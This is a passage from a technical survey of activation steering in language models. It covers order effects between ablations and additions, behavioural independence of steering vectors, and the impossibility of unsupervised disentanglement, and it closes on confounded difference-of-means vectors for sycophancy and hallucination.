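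Order also matters when the developer combines ablation and addition. If the developer ablates $u$ and then adds $\beta v$, the result is $P_u h + \beta v$. If the addition comes first, the ablation also removes $\beta (u \cdot v) u$, the part of $\beta v$ that lies along $u$, and the result is $P_u h + \beta v - \beta (u \cdot v) u$.

The table shows both cases for $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, so $u \cdot v = 0.6$. The activation starts at $(5, 5)$.

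| First edit | Second edit | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate $u$ | Ablate $v$ | (0, 5) | (−2.4, 1.8) |
| Ablate $v$ | Ablate $u$ | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |
| Ablate $u$ | Add $5v$ | (0, 5) | (3, 9) |
| Add $5v$ | Ablate $u$ | (8, 9) | (0, 9) |

In each of the first two rows, only the second ablation fully succeeds. In the third, the addition puts back a component of 3 along $u$, whatever the activation was. If $u$ were a refusal direction, every token would end up with the same amount of refusal. The fourth row avoids this but shortens the added vector from length 5 to length 4. Roughly the same thing happens in the common practice of adding at one layer and ablating at all of them, since a later ablation removes whatever the addition put along $u$.

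Removing both directions at once avoids an order effect between ablations. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula $h' = (I - P)h$, where $P$ projects onto the subspace that the directions span. In the example, this leaves $(0, 0)$. Alternating the two separate ablations approaches the same point, because each step after the first multiplies the remaining vector's length by 0.6.

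The size of the order effect is a poor measure of how separate two directions are. For an activation in the plane of $u$ and $v$, the effect equals the activation's length times the cosine and sine of the angle between $u$ and $v$. The product of the cosine and sine is 0.48 at a cosine of 0.6 and peaks at 0.5 when the angle is 45 degrees. It falls to 0.14 at a cosine of 0.99, because ablating either of two nearly parallel directions does almost the same thing, so the order matters little.

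### Edits that cannot be undone

Strictly speaking, ablations do not fit the definition, because every element of a group has an inverse and an ablation does not. It sends different activations to the same point, so it cannot be undone. Ablations belong to a monoid, a set of operations that meets the other requirements of a group but may lack inverses.

Irreversibility is a minor problem for the definition. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) extends it to irreversible actions. In one example, an agent moves around a ring of cells, one of which contains food. The agent can retrace its steps but cannot restore food it has eaten. The equivariance equation stays the same because its derivation doesn't use inverses. The requirement that each factor change only its own part also still applies. Two ablations at right angles meet this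 requirement, since each sets its own coordinate to zero whether or not the other is applied.

Adding a steering vector does have an inverse, which is subtracting it, but the model stays coherent only within a limited range of strengths. Ghasemi and colleagues steered Qwen-2.5-7B towards two traits at once by adding vectors, and had another model rate the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence was 92.9 without steering, 90.1 at half their reference strength, 45.8 at full strength, 6.0 at double and 0.0 at four times. A bounded range of strengths is not a group, because two shifts within the range can add up to one outside it. Any claim that two vectors are independent "at every strength" therefore has to mean every strength at which the model still writes coherent text.

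Rotations avoid part of this difficulty because they keep the length of the activation fixed. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, steer by rotating activations within a plane that contains the target direction, and show that addition and ablation are special cases. One can undo a rotation by a fixed angle, so such rotations form a genuine group, and in planes that overlap at an angle they generally do not commute. (Turning every activation to the same target angle loses the original angle, and so cannot be undone.)

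Ghasemi and colleagues applied such steering for two traits in sequence. On a scale from 0 to 10, the unsteered Llama model scored 6.75 for empathy. Steering for empathy and then sycophancy left the score at 6.75, while the opposite order raised it to 7.31. For the traits concise and expert, the order changed both scores by less than 0.4. This is direct but weak evidence of an order effect in steering. Neither order moved sycophancy noticeably, and all the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is an average over only 16 answers.

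### Moving the requirement to behaviour

A developer cares about what the model does, so the useful version of the requirement concerns behaviour scores. Write $y_A(\alpha, \beta)$ for the score of behaviour A when the model runs with $\alpha u + \beta v$ added, and $y_B(\alpha, \beta)$ for the score of behaviour B. Then the two vectors are independent if, for every pair of strengths in the working range,

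$$y_A(\alpha, \beta) = y_A(\alpha, 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_B(\alpha, \beta) = y_B(0, \beta).$$

Vector B must leave behaviour A unchanged at every strength of vector A, and vice versa. Each vector must also change its own behaviour, because otherwise two vectors that have no effect on either behaviour would qualify. This has the same form as the original condition, with the two scores in place of the parts $Z_1$ and $Z_2$.

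Requiring this at every strength of A covers two of the three kinds of failure at once. The change that B makes to behaviour A splits into the cross-effect and the interaction:

$$y_A(\alpha, \beta) - y_A(\alpha, 0) = \underbrace{y_A(0, \beta) - y_A(0, 0)}_{\text{cross-effect}} + \underbrace{I_A(\alpha, \beta)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction is zero by definition at $\alpha = 0$, so the cross-effect must vanish, and then the interaction must vanish at all other strengths. A developer who uses ablations or rotations needs to check for order effects separately.

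Another advantage of the strict requirement is that it does not depend on the scale of the score, because a score that B does not change is unchanged on any scale. The presence of an interaction can depend on the scale. In the earlier example of a cross-effect without an interaction, the sycophancy scores were 40% without steering, 20% with A, 50% with B and 30% with both. Adding the effects in percentage points correctly predicts 30% for both, but adding them in log-odds predicts 27%, so there is an interaction on that scale.

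Looking at behaviour also explains why the angle between $u$ and $v$ mattered so little above. Suppose sycophancy depends on the activation only through its dot product with a vector $p$. Then adding $\beta v$ leaves sycophancy unchanged exactly when $p \cdot v = 0$, which does not depend on $u$. If $p = u$ and the cosine between $u$ and $v$ is 0.99, adding $v$ changes sycophancy almost as much as adding $u$ does, even though the pair passed the test at the edited layer. If $u = (1, 0)$, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $p = (0.8, -0.6)$, adding $v$ has no effect on sycophancy, even though $u$ and $v$ are far from perpendicular. Real models are more complicated because their later layers are not linear.

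The behavioural form is weaker than the original definition in one respect, because it compares averages over a set of prompts. An average can stay the same even when B makes half the answers more sycophantic and the other half less. This could realistically happen, since Tan and colleagues found that some vectors shift behaviour in the wrong direction on almost half the inputs, so one should also compare the scores prompt by prompt.

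### When an edit can reproduce a real change

A stronger claim than independence would be that adding $u$ does to the activations what a real change in the concept would have done. That is equivariance, and it is not always possible. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, gives the exact condition. Let $\psi$ be the part of a network that turns a state of the world $s$ into features, and let $\tau$ be a change in the world. A matching operation on the features exists if and only if

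$$\psi(s_1) = \psi(s_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; \psi(\tau s_1) = \psi(\tau s_2).$$

If the encoder gives two states the same features before the change, it must also give them the same features afterward, because an operation on features receives the same input for both states and can produce only one output. Sun calls this the fibre condition, after the mathematical term for a set of states that share the same features.

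An encoder that loses information can still match some changes to its input. For example, an encoder that keeps the first of two numbers and discards the second can match a change that doubles both, but not one that swaps them, because the swap puts the discarded number first. Something similar could happen with sycophancy. A less sycophantic model should contradict a user who is wrong and still agree with one who is right. If the activation that the developer edits is the same in both cases, any edit computed from that activation alone will produce the same replacement, which can't be right for both.

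Sun tested the condition on image-recognition networks by rotating an image's colours around the colour circle and, separately, by blurring it with simulated heat flow. Sun took pairs of images for which a network's outputs were nearly the same (as close as the closest 1% of random pairs) and applied the same change to both images. Across four networks, 25–46% of the pairs stayed that close after the colour change and 58–82% after the blur, compared with 1% expected by chance. The condition therefore held roughly but far from exactly.

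Sun also used the colour experiments to examine what form a matching operation would take. As the hue goes once around the colour circle, the features trace a closed loop. Sun split each loop into a rotation that turns once per circuit, one that turns twice, and so on. The first two accounted for 84–88% of the variation and lay in nearly the same planes for objects of different shapes. Group representation theory predicts rotations of this kind if changes of hue act linearly and continuously on the features, but it doesn't predict that the first two would dominate. Untrained networks had much of the same structure, so most of it comes from the images and the architecture.

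Even so, a single linear operation for each change of hue often failed to carry features from one colour to another. At five sites in the networks, the best local method, which used a different operation for each 40-degree segment of the hue circle, did 1.55 to 15.94 times as well as leaving the features alone. The best global method scored between 0.08 and 0.84 on the same measure, which is worse than leaving them alone. Accuracy also fell in deeper layers. On a scale where 0 is no better than no edit and 1 matches an actual recoloured image, a linear operator in one network dropped from 0.602 at an early layer to 0.099 at a late one. A steering vector is even simpler than a linear operator because it makes the same shift everywhere.

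Two of Sun's results are reasons for caution about judging steering by geometry. A random rotation of the feature space, not fitted to any data, got the best score on a geometric measure of agreement with the true colour change at 15 of 42 sites, ahead of operators that Sun had fitted to that change. At each of these sites, the rotation was worse than no edit when judged by the network's output, and an object detector that received the edited features no longer gave matching detections. Sun also found that the global linear operators were the most consistent when the same total change was reached by different routes, but reproduced the real change worst. Adding steering vectors is perfectly consistent in this sense, and that consistency is equally poor evidence that the vectors have the effects their labels describe.

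These were vision networks, and hue is unusually convenient to study because a computer can re-render an image in any colour and supply the correct answer. We have no comparable way to rewrite a conversation to be 20% more sycophantic.

### Whether a steered model computes from the edited state

The nearest equivalent for language models is a test whose correct answer is known because the task is artificial. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Each of the eight states had a visible part, which depended only on which moves had occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depended on their order. The moves came from one of two non-commutative groups of eight elements, $Q_8$ or $D_8$.

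The researchers then edited the activation at the token for the current state so that it encoded the opposite hidden bit, without changing the text. If the model computes from this activation, its next answer should be the next move applied to the edited state. In a Qwen model, this happened in 80% of cases for $Q_8$ and 91% for $D_8$, compared with about 2% for equally complex edits in random directions. The rates in a Mistral model were 93% and 94%. This is close to a check of equivariance, because editing the state and then letting the model make a move usually gave the same result as making that move from the edited state.

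Two further checks suggest that the edit did not merely push the model towards a particular answer. When the researchers kept the edited state and changed the next move, the answer changed to match. When they copied in the activation from another sequence, where a different answer had come next, the Qwen model followed the current move in 80% of the $Q_8$ cases and gave the copied sequence's answer in 20%.

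Ordinary steering did not pass the corresponding test. Shih and colleagues used function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They used one to make Qwen change present-tense verbs to the past tense and another to make Llama translate English into Spanish. They tested each vector on prompts with scrambled demonstrations. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation, at the chosen layer and all later ones, with the activation from a correct prompt.

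| Edit to the scrambled prompt | Qwen, share of reference effect | Llama, share of reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The natural difference is the distance between the activations for the scrambled and correct prompts. At their usual strength, the steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. They changed the answer by pushing the activation far beyond where a correct prompt would have put it. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including one from a different task, did at least as well as the intended vector, although a random vector did much worse.

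The study covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and it edits only the last token of the prompt. The state a correct prompt produces may be spread over several tokens or layers. Still, a vector that produces the right behaviour does not necessarily reproduce the change its label describes. For the safety concepts, a developer can therefore test only the behavioural requirement directly.

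### Predicting order effects in training

Order effects have had more practical use in the study of training. When a model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, the second step starts from weights that the first has already changed. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two losses at the starting weights, $H_A$ and $H_B$ the matrices of second derivatives, and $\eta$ a small step size. After a step on A, the gradient for B is approximately $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. Working out both orders and subtracting gives

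$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2 \left(H_B g_A - H_A g_B\right).$$

The expression in brackets is a commutator, or Lie bracket. The formula for ablations is a special case, because ablating $u$ is the same as taking a gradient step of size 1 on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(u \cdot h)^2$, with the activation in place of the weights. The approximation is exact in this case. An addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so the corresponding loss has zero second derivatives, and the commutator of two additions is zero.

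Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used the commutator to predict which of two training orders would give a lower loss on a third dataset. With one step on each dataset, the prediction was right in 98.1% of cases for training on instructions and 98.9% for training on human preferences. With 20 steps on each, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The weights also keep a trace of the training order, which fades with further training. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, compared pairs of models that had trained on the same data in opposite orders, and used the commutator to identify which model had trained in which order, with 92% accuracy.

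The method has limits even in its own field. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested it on small image classifiers that learned one task and then another. The size of the commutator had a rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.83 with the effect of order on the first task when the network had learned that task well. The correlation was 0.03 in one setting and 0.29 in another when the network had only half learned it.

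These results all concern training updates, which change weights, rather than steering, which changes activations, but they suggest what a predictor for steering might look like. The commutator of two additions at the edited layer is always zero, so it cannot distinguish pairs of vectors that interact from pairs that don't. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 y_A / \partial\alpha\,\partial\beta$ would be more useful, because it measures how much adding a little of vector B changes the effect of adding a little of vector A. It describes the interaction at small strengths, and Sweeney's accuracy fell over 20 steps, which is a reason to doubt that it would hold at large ones.

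### Concepts that overlap in meaning

The most serious objection to using the symmetry definition here is that safety concepts may not form a direct product, in which either factor can always change without the other. In the earlier example, a user insists on a potassium value of 6.2 when the patient's record has 4.2. An answer that accepts 6.2 is sycophantic because it agrees uncritically, and it is also a hallucination under Siu and colleagues' definition because it contradicts the supplied context. No steering method can make this answer less sycophantic about the number while keeping that contradiction, because the overlap comes from the definitions of the two concepts.

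The definition does not require every named concept to have its own factor. For example, rotations about three axes do not separate from one another, but they can share one part of the representation that is separate from colour. Similarly, a developer could treat endorsing a user's false claim, the behaviour that the two concepts share, as its own factor and measure it on separate prompts. The developer could then test whether flattery about matters of taste, which involves no false claim, is independent of inventing facts that nobody asked the model to accept.

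Some researchers already do something like this with the vectors themselves. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a direction for refusal and one for abstention, where a model declines because it lacks a reliable answer, and removes from each its projection onto the other:

$$u^{\perp} = u - (u \cdot v)\,v, \qquad v^{\perp} = v - (u \cdot v)\,u.$$

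Removing from each direction its projection onto the other is a sensible way to study what is distinctive about each, but it does not produce a pair that is safe to use together. For $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the results are $(0.64, -0.48)$ and $(0, 0.8)$, which have a cosine of −0.6. In general, the procedure only reverses the sign of the original cosine. To get two directions at right angles, one has to correct only one of them, and the other then keeps the whole shared part. The correction may also remove the wrong thing, because a shared direction in the activations does not necessarily correspond to a shared meaning.

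Splitting off the overlap works as a reply only if the developer fixes the factors, and the prompts that measure each of them, before running the test. Otherwise, the developer could redraw the factors after seeing the results and move any failure into a shared factor. If only one factor is left, the definition holds trivially.

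## Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the separate factors

To use the symmetry definition, someone first has to say what the factors are. In the 2010s, many researchers tried to build an algorithm that could find them given only a large collection of images or texts. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that no algorithm can do this for arbitrary data. The theorem is relevant to steering because some methods look for directions in a model's activations without using labels.

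### The theorem

The theorem concerns data generated in two steps. First, $d$ factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, such as the size and brightness of a ball, take random values. Then a process such as a graphics engine turns these values into an observation $x$. The factors are statistically independent, so their joint density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. The algorithm receives many observations but not the factor values that produced them.

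If there is more than one factor, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$, from the set of possible values of $z$ onto itself, with these two properties:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \;\text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \;\text{ for all } u.$$

A change in any one factor in $z$ changes every coordinate of $f(z)$, so $f$ mixes the factors completely. But $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$.

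Suppose a generator $G$ draws the images from $z$. A second generator starts from $\hat z = f(z)$, undoes $f$ and then runs $G$, so it produces the same images with the same frequencies. A code that separates the coordinates of $z$ mixes those of $\hat z$, and vice versa. Since the images are identical, they provide no basis for choosing one set of factors over the other. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this result holds even with infinite data.

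### The proof

The proof constructs $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, $g_i(z) = P(z_i \le \text{its observed value})$. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has the same percentile in a standard normal distribution. Call this map $h$. The results are independent standard normal variables.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The results are still independent standard normal variables.
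4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

In one line,

$$f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g.$$

Only step 3 mixes coordinates, so by the chain rule $\partial f_i / \partial u_j$ is the matrix entry $A_{ij}$ times some non-zero numbers, and is therefore not zero. Locatello and colleagues get infinitely many such functions by taking $A = I - 2vv^\top$, where $v$ has first entry $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and all other entries $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$. Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix.

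### Two factors and a 45-degree rotation

If there are two factors and both are standard normal already, only the rotation remains. Turning by 45 degrees gives

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each new variable has variance $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so $\hat z$ is again a pair of independent standard normal variables. Forré (2026) notes in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* that the same holds for any rotation or reflection in any number of dimensions.

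Let $z_1$ be the ball's size and $z_2$ its brightness, both in standard deviations from the mean. A ball at $(1, 1)$ has $\hat z = (0, 1.41)$. If it grows to $(2, 1)$ with the same brightness, both coordinates of $\hat z$ change, giving $(0.71, 2.12)$. A world whose basic factors were "size minus brightness" and "size plus brightness" would produce the same pictures as ours.

Unlabelled data can resolve this ambiguity when the factors are not normally distributed and the observations are a linear mixture of them. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are dependent: at the far right corner, the vertical coordinate can only be zero. An algorithm can use such dependence to rule out the rotated coordinates. Forré proves that data from an invertible, noise-free linear mixture determine non-normal factors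 up to their order, scale, sign and offset.

The theorem allows non-linear processes, and converting to the normal distribution and back removes the clue. For example, suppose the uniform factors are $(0.50, 0.84)$ and only the first is raised, to 0.84. Step 2 turns the original and changed points into $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the rotation takes these to $(-0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0, 1.41)$, and step 4 returns $(0.24, 0.76)$ and $(0.50, 0.92)$. Changing one factor has changed both new coordinates, yet the full set of transformed points still fills the square evenly.

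Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that a similar result for non-linear mixtures had been known since 1999. They added an explicit construction in which every factor affects every coordinate.

### Twelve thousand models

The methods of the day might still have worked on ordinary images, so Locatello and colleagues tested them too. The leading methods were variants of the VAE, most of which added a penalty to push the coordinates of the code towards statistical independence. The researchers trained six of them on seven image sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each, for a total of 12,600 models with the same network architecture. No model saw the factors behind the images during training, but the researchers knew them and could score the finished models on six measures of disentanglement.

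The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, which often made a run with a poor setting score higher than a run with a good one.

The researchers also could not identify the good runs without labels. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructs its images, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. In another test, the researchers used labels from one image set to choose a method and penalty strength, then applied those settings to a different set. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model.

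| | Same image set, new seed | Different image set |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure of disentanglement | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The penalties did not fully achieve their own aim either. A VAE's encoder gives a distribution of codes for each image, and researchers use the mean of that distribution as the image's code. The penalties generally made the coordinates of sampled codes uncorrelated, but the coordinates of the means often remained correlated.

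*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports an extended study that covered more than 14,000 models and added photographs of a robotic arm, with much the same outcome. These scores are now dated, since they describe small image models designed in 2017 and 2018. They also don't follow from the theorem, which concerns what data can determine, not what a particular method will learn.

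### Information that removes the ambiguity

The theorem shows that a world with mixed factors *could* have produced the same data. It does not show that such a world is plausible, or that a trained network will find the mixed factors. The alternative engine has to undo $f$ before it draws anything, which may make it much stranger than the original. Locatello and colleagues say themselves that real data may have structure that an algorithm could exploit, provided that its built-in assumptions match that structure. (They prove the theorem only for independent factors, but expect something similar for dependent ones.)

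The theorem also assumes that the algorithm receives only separate, unlabelled observations. Each kind of extra information in the table would rule out the 45-degree rotation in the ball example.

| Extra information | Why it rules out the rotation |
|---|---|
| Labels for size | They match $z_1$ and neither coordinate of $\hat z$ |
| A batch in which size has a standard deviation of 2 | In that batch, $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ have a covariance of 1.5 and so are not independent |
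| Pairs of images known to differ in one factor | Both coordinates of $\hat z$ differ |
| Records of an action that changes only size | The action changes both coordinates of $\hat z$ |

The second row uses an auxiliary variable, in this case the batch an image came from. Other examples are time and class labels. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) lists such variables among the main ways to restore identifiability, along with the assumption that each factor affects only a few other factors or a few parts of the observation. It warns that real data often fail to meet these conditions.

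One can also restrict the engine. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that the factors change the observation in directions at right angles to each other:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_i} \cdot \frac{\partial G}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

Under some technical conditions, they prove that unlabelled data then determine the factors up to their order and the scale on which each is measured. If the factors are independent, at most one may be Gaussian. Suppose that two independent Gaussian factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are the horizontal and vertical positions of a dot. After a 45-degree rotation, the new factors still move the dot at right angles to each other, so the assumption does not exclude them. If the factors are dependent, every combination of their values must be possible.

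This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge. The theorem allows any engine, and their assumption rules out most of the alternatives its proof relies on.

### Still images and actions

The symmetry definition also requires a rule for how each action changes the code, and still images cannot supply it. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* proves this by comparing worlds that have the same states and symmetry group but whose actions have different effects. For example, repeating an action cycles an object's colour through red, green and blue in one world, and through red, blue and green in another. Both worlds could produce the same unordered set of photographs.

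With three colours, the two worlds differ only in direction. If a code places the colours at equal distances around a circle, the action is a turn of 120 degrees one way or the other. With four colours, the code may be wrong. For example, the code might place red, green, blue and yellow at quarter turns when the action goes from red to blue to green to yellow. Red and blue are then at opposite points, so a matrix that takes red to blue must also take blue to red. But the action takes blue to green, so no linear rule fits it.

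Transitions, which record an observation, the action taken and the next observation, determine the order. The researchers trained a VAE on transitions from a world where a disc moves on a plane with wrap-around edges. The model had one matrix per action, as in Quessard and colleagues' method. The learned matrices were very close to the ideal rotations, with a mean squared difference of about $10^{-4}$.

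But the researchers had fixed some matrix entries in advance so that each action changed only its own pair of coordinates. When they let the model learn every entry, it still represented the actions linearly but mixed horizontal with vertical position. A model can learn from transitions what the actions do, but separating their effects requires a further constraint, such as the penalty that Quessard and colleagues used.

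### Finding factors from the shape of the data

*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* presents GEOMANCER, an algorithm that needs neither labels nor actions. It works only if it is given the true distances between neighbouring data points and each factor has non-trivial holonomy.

Holonomy is the change in an arrow's direction after someone carries it around a closed loop without turning it relative to the surface. On a globe, an arrow carried from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole returns turned by 90 degrees. On a flat sheet, an arrow carried around any closed loop returns unchanged.

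Suppose the data have two factors and the values of each form a sphere. If an arrow points along the first sphere, carrying it around a loop can turn it but never tip it towards the second. The directions at each point therefore split into two sets that no loop mixes. In 1952, Georges de Rham proved the converse, that under certain conditions a space whose directions split in this way is a product of separate parts. GEOMANCER cannot check every loop, so it approximates their combined effect with random walks between neighbouring data points.

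On artificial data, GEOMANCER recovered up to five factors. The researchers also rendered pictures of a toy rabbit in every orientation and with light from every direction, and gave the algorithm several descriptions of the same scenes. The table shows the average angle between the directions it found and the true ones.

| Input to GEOMANCER | Average error |
|---|---|
| True orientation and light direction | 0.024 |
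| The same numbers after a random rotation | 0.024 |
| The same numbers, each rescaled at random | 0.72 |
| The same numbers after a random linear map | 1.42 |
| Pixels | 1.25 |
| Codes from a VAE | 1.30 |
| Chance | 1.26 |

A random linear map, which keeps all the information about the scene but distorts the distances, reduced accuracy to chance. The method therefore turns the problem of finding factors into one of finding the right distances, which remained unsolved for images.

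This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because distances are extra information. The functions $f$ in the theorem preserve probabilities but generally change distances. The 45-degree rotation of two normal variables is an exception that preserves both. The holonomy condition excludes it because the rotation acts on a flat plane, where an arrow carried around any loop returns unchanged.

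The same exclusion applies to activation addition. Adding multiples of two steering vectors moves an activation within a flat plane, so even if we knew every distance exactly, we could not tell which two directions in that plane belong to separate concepts.

### Steering vectors with and without labels

The theorem doesn't apply to a difference-of-means steering vector, because the researcher labels the texts by sorting them into those that show the behaviour and those that show its opposite. Labelling doesn't ensure that the vector changes only one concept, but the theorem gives no reason to think that such a vector is impossible to find.

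Directions found without labels need a stated assumption, and the usual one is sparsity. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions $a_1, \dots, a_M$ and writes each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0.$$

Sparsity can remove the ambiguity if, for example, there are two concepts and every text expresses only one of them. The activations then lie on two crossing lines. Describing an activation takes one non-zero number along the true directions but two along directions turned by 45 degrees, so choosing the directions that give the fewest non-zero numbers recovers the true ones. If every text expressed both concepts in normally distributed amounts, sparsity would not identify the true directions.

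Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a general version in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Suppose at most $K$ of $M$ well-separated directions describe each activation exactly, and the data cover every combination of $K$ directions. Then no other dictionary can describe the data with fewer directions per activation, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

To test whether real activations are sparse in this sense, Peng and colleagues checked predictions of the theory on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 directions also appeared in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 directions. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard method that does not assume sparsity, mostly found no shared directions.

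Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, found less stability when they trained the same autoencoder repeatedly on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Matched directions from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of directions that the two runs used for the same activation had an overlap of only 0.40, where 1 means identical. A version that allowed negative coefficients raised this overlap to 0.63. On artificial data that really were sparse, their best version reached 0.997. They also prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary of directions can fail to determine which of them describe a given activation.

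*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea directly to steering. The method trains on differences between the activations of two texts, without labels for which concepts differ. If concepts are linear in the activations and the pairs are varied enough, the data determine the steering vectors only up to an invertible linear mixture, so each vector found could still change every concept. Adding sparsity and a stronger condition on variety determines the vectors up to order and scale.

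They scored how well the directions they found in Gemma-2-2B matched the true labels, where 1 is a perfect match. The table compares their method with an existing sparse autoencoder and with a linear probe, a classifier trained on the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Existing sparse autoencoder | Linear probe (uses labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
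| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large on simple words but smaller on the safety concepts, and for refusal it is well within the variation between runs. Using labels for sycophancy or refusal, where they exist, works much better.

The condition on variety is also hard to meet when concepts overlap. For sycophancy and hallucination, the data must include some pairs of texts in which sycophancy changes but hallucination doesn't, and others in which hallucination changes but sycophancy doesn't. Other concepts may change in the same pairs. If sycophancy and hallucination always appear and disappear together, as they do when a model accepts a user's wrong potassium value, Joshi and colleagues' guarantee does not apply.

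## Whether a steering vector corresponds to one concept

When a researcher sorts texts into sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups, the groups may also differ in ways the researcher did not choose, and a difference-of-means vector contains all of these differences. If the sycophancy vector partly encodes hallucination and the hallucination vector partly encodes sycophancy, steering with either one will change both behaviours.

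### What a difference of means picks up

Suppose the activation for a text is $s\,u + t\,w$, where $s$ is 1 if the answer is sycophantic and 0 if not, and $t$ is 1 if it invents a fact and 0 if not. Let $u = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, so the model itself keeps the two concepts apart. The researcher has 200 texts:

| | Invents a fact | Invents nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 80 | 20 |
| Not sycophantic | 20 | 80 |

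The average activation is $(1, 0.8)$ for the sycophantic texts and $(0, 0.2)$ for the others, so the sycophancy vector is $(1, 0.6)$. The same calculation gives a hallucination vector of $(0.6, 1)$. Subtracting the sycophancy vector removes one unit of sycophancy and 0.6 units of hallucination. Subtracting both vectors removes 1.6 units of each, 60% more than intended. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.88, although the underlying directions are at right angles.

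With 50 texts in each cell, the sycophancy vector would have been $(1, 0)$. The researcher can also repair the vector afterwards by subtracting 0.6 times the hallucination vector, which gives $(0.64, 0)$. The 0.6 comes from the counts (80% minus 20%), not from the angle between the vectors. Removing the sycophancy vector's projection onto the hallucination vector would instead subtract 0.88 times the hallucination vector and give $(0.47, -0.28)$. Subtracting that vector to suppress sycophancy would increase hallucination.

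These repairs require labels for the second concept, and no dataset has labels for every concept. Panickssery and colleagues' paired prompts cancel whatever the two prompts share, but systematic differences in topic, style, formatting or length can remain, as Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*.

They measured the damage by deliberately adding a confound to the training data for ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered answers from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept expression, relevance to the instruction and fluency. For each concept, they built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed each vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from the average for the target concept. The vectors from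 the skewed sets had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and the score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed sets.

### When different vectors have the same effect

A vector free of confounds might still not be the only one that works. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the model's outputs cannot single out one vector as the direction for a concept. For small edits, the change in the logits is approximately

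$$o(h + \alpha v) - o(h) \approx \alpha J v,$$

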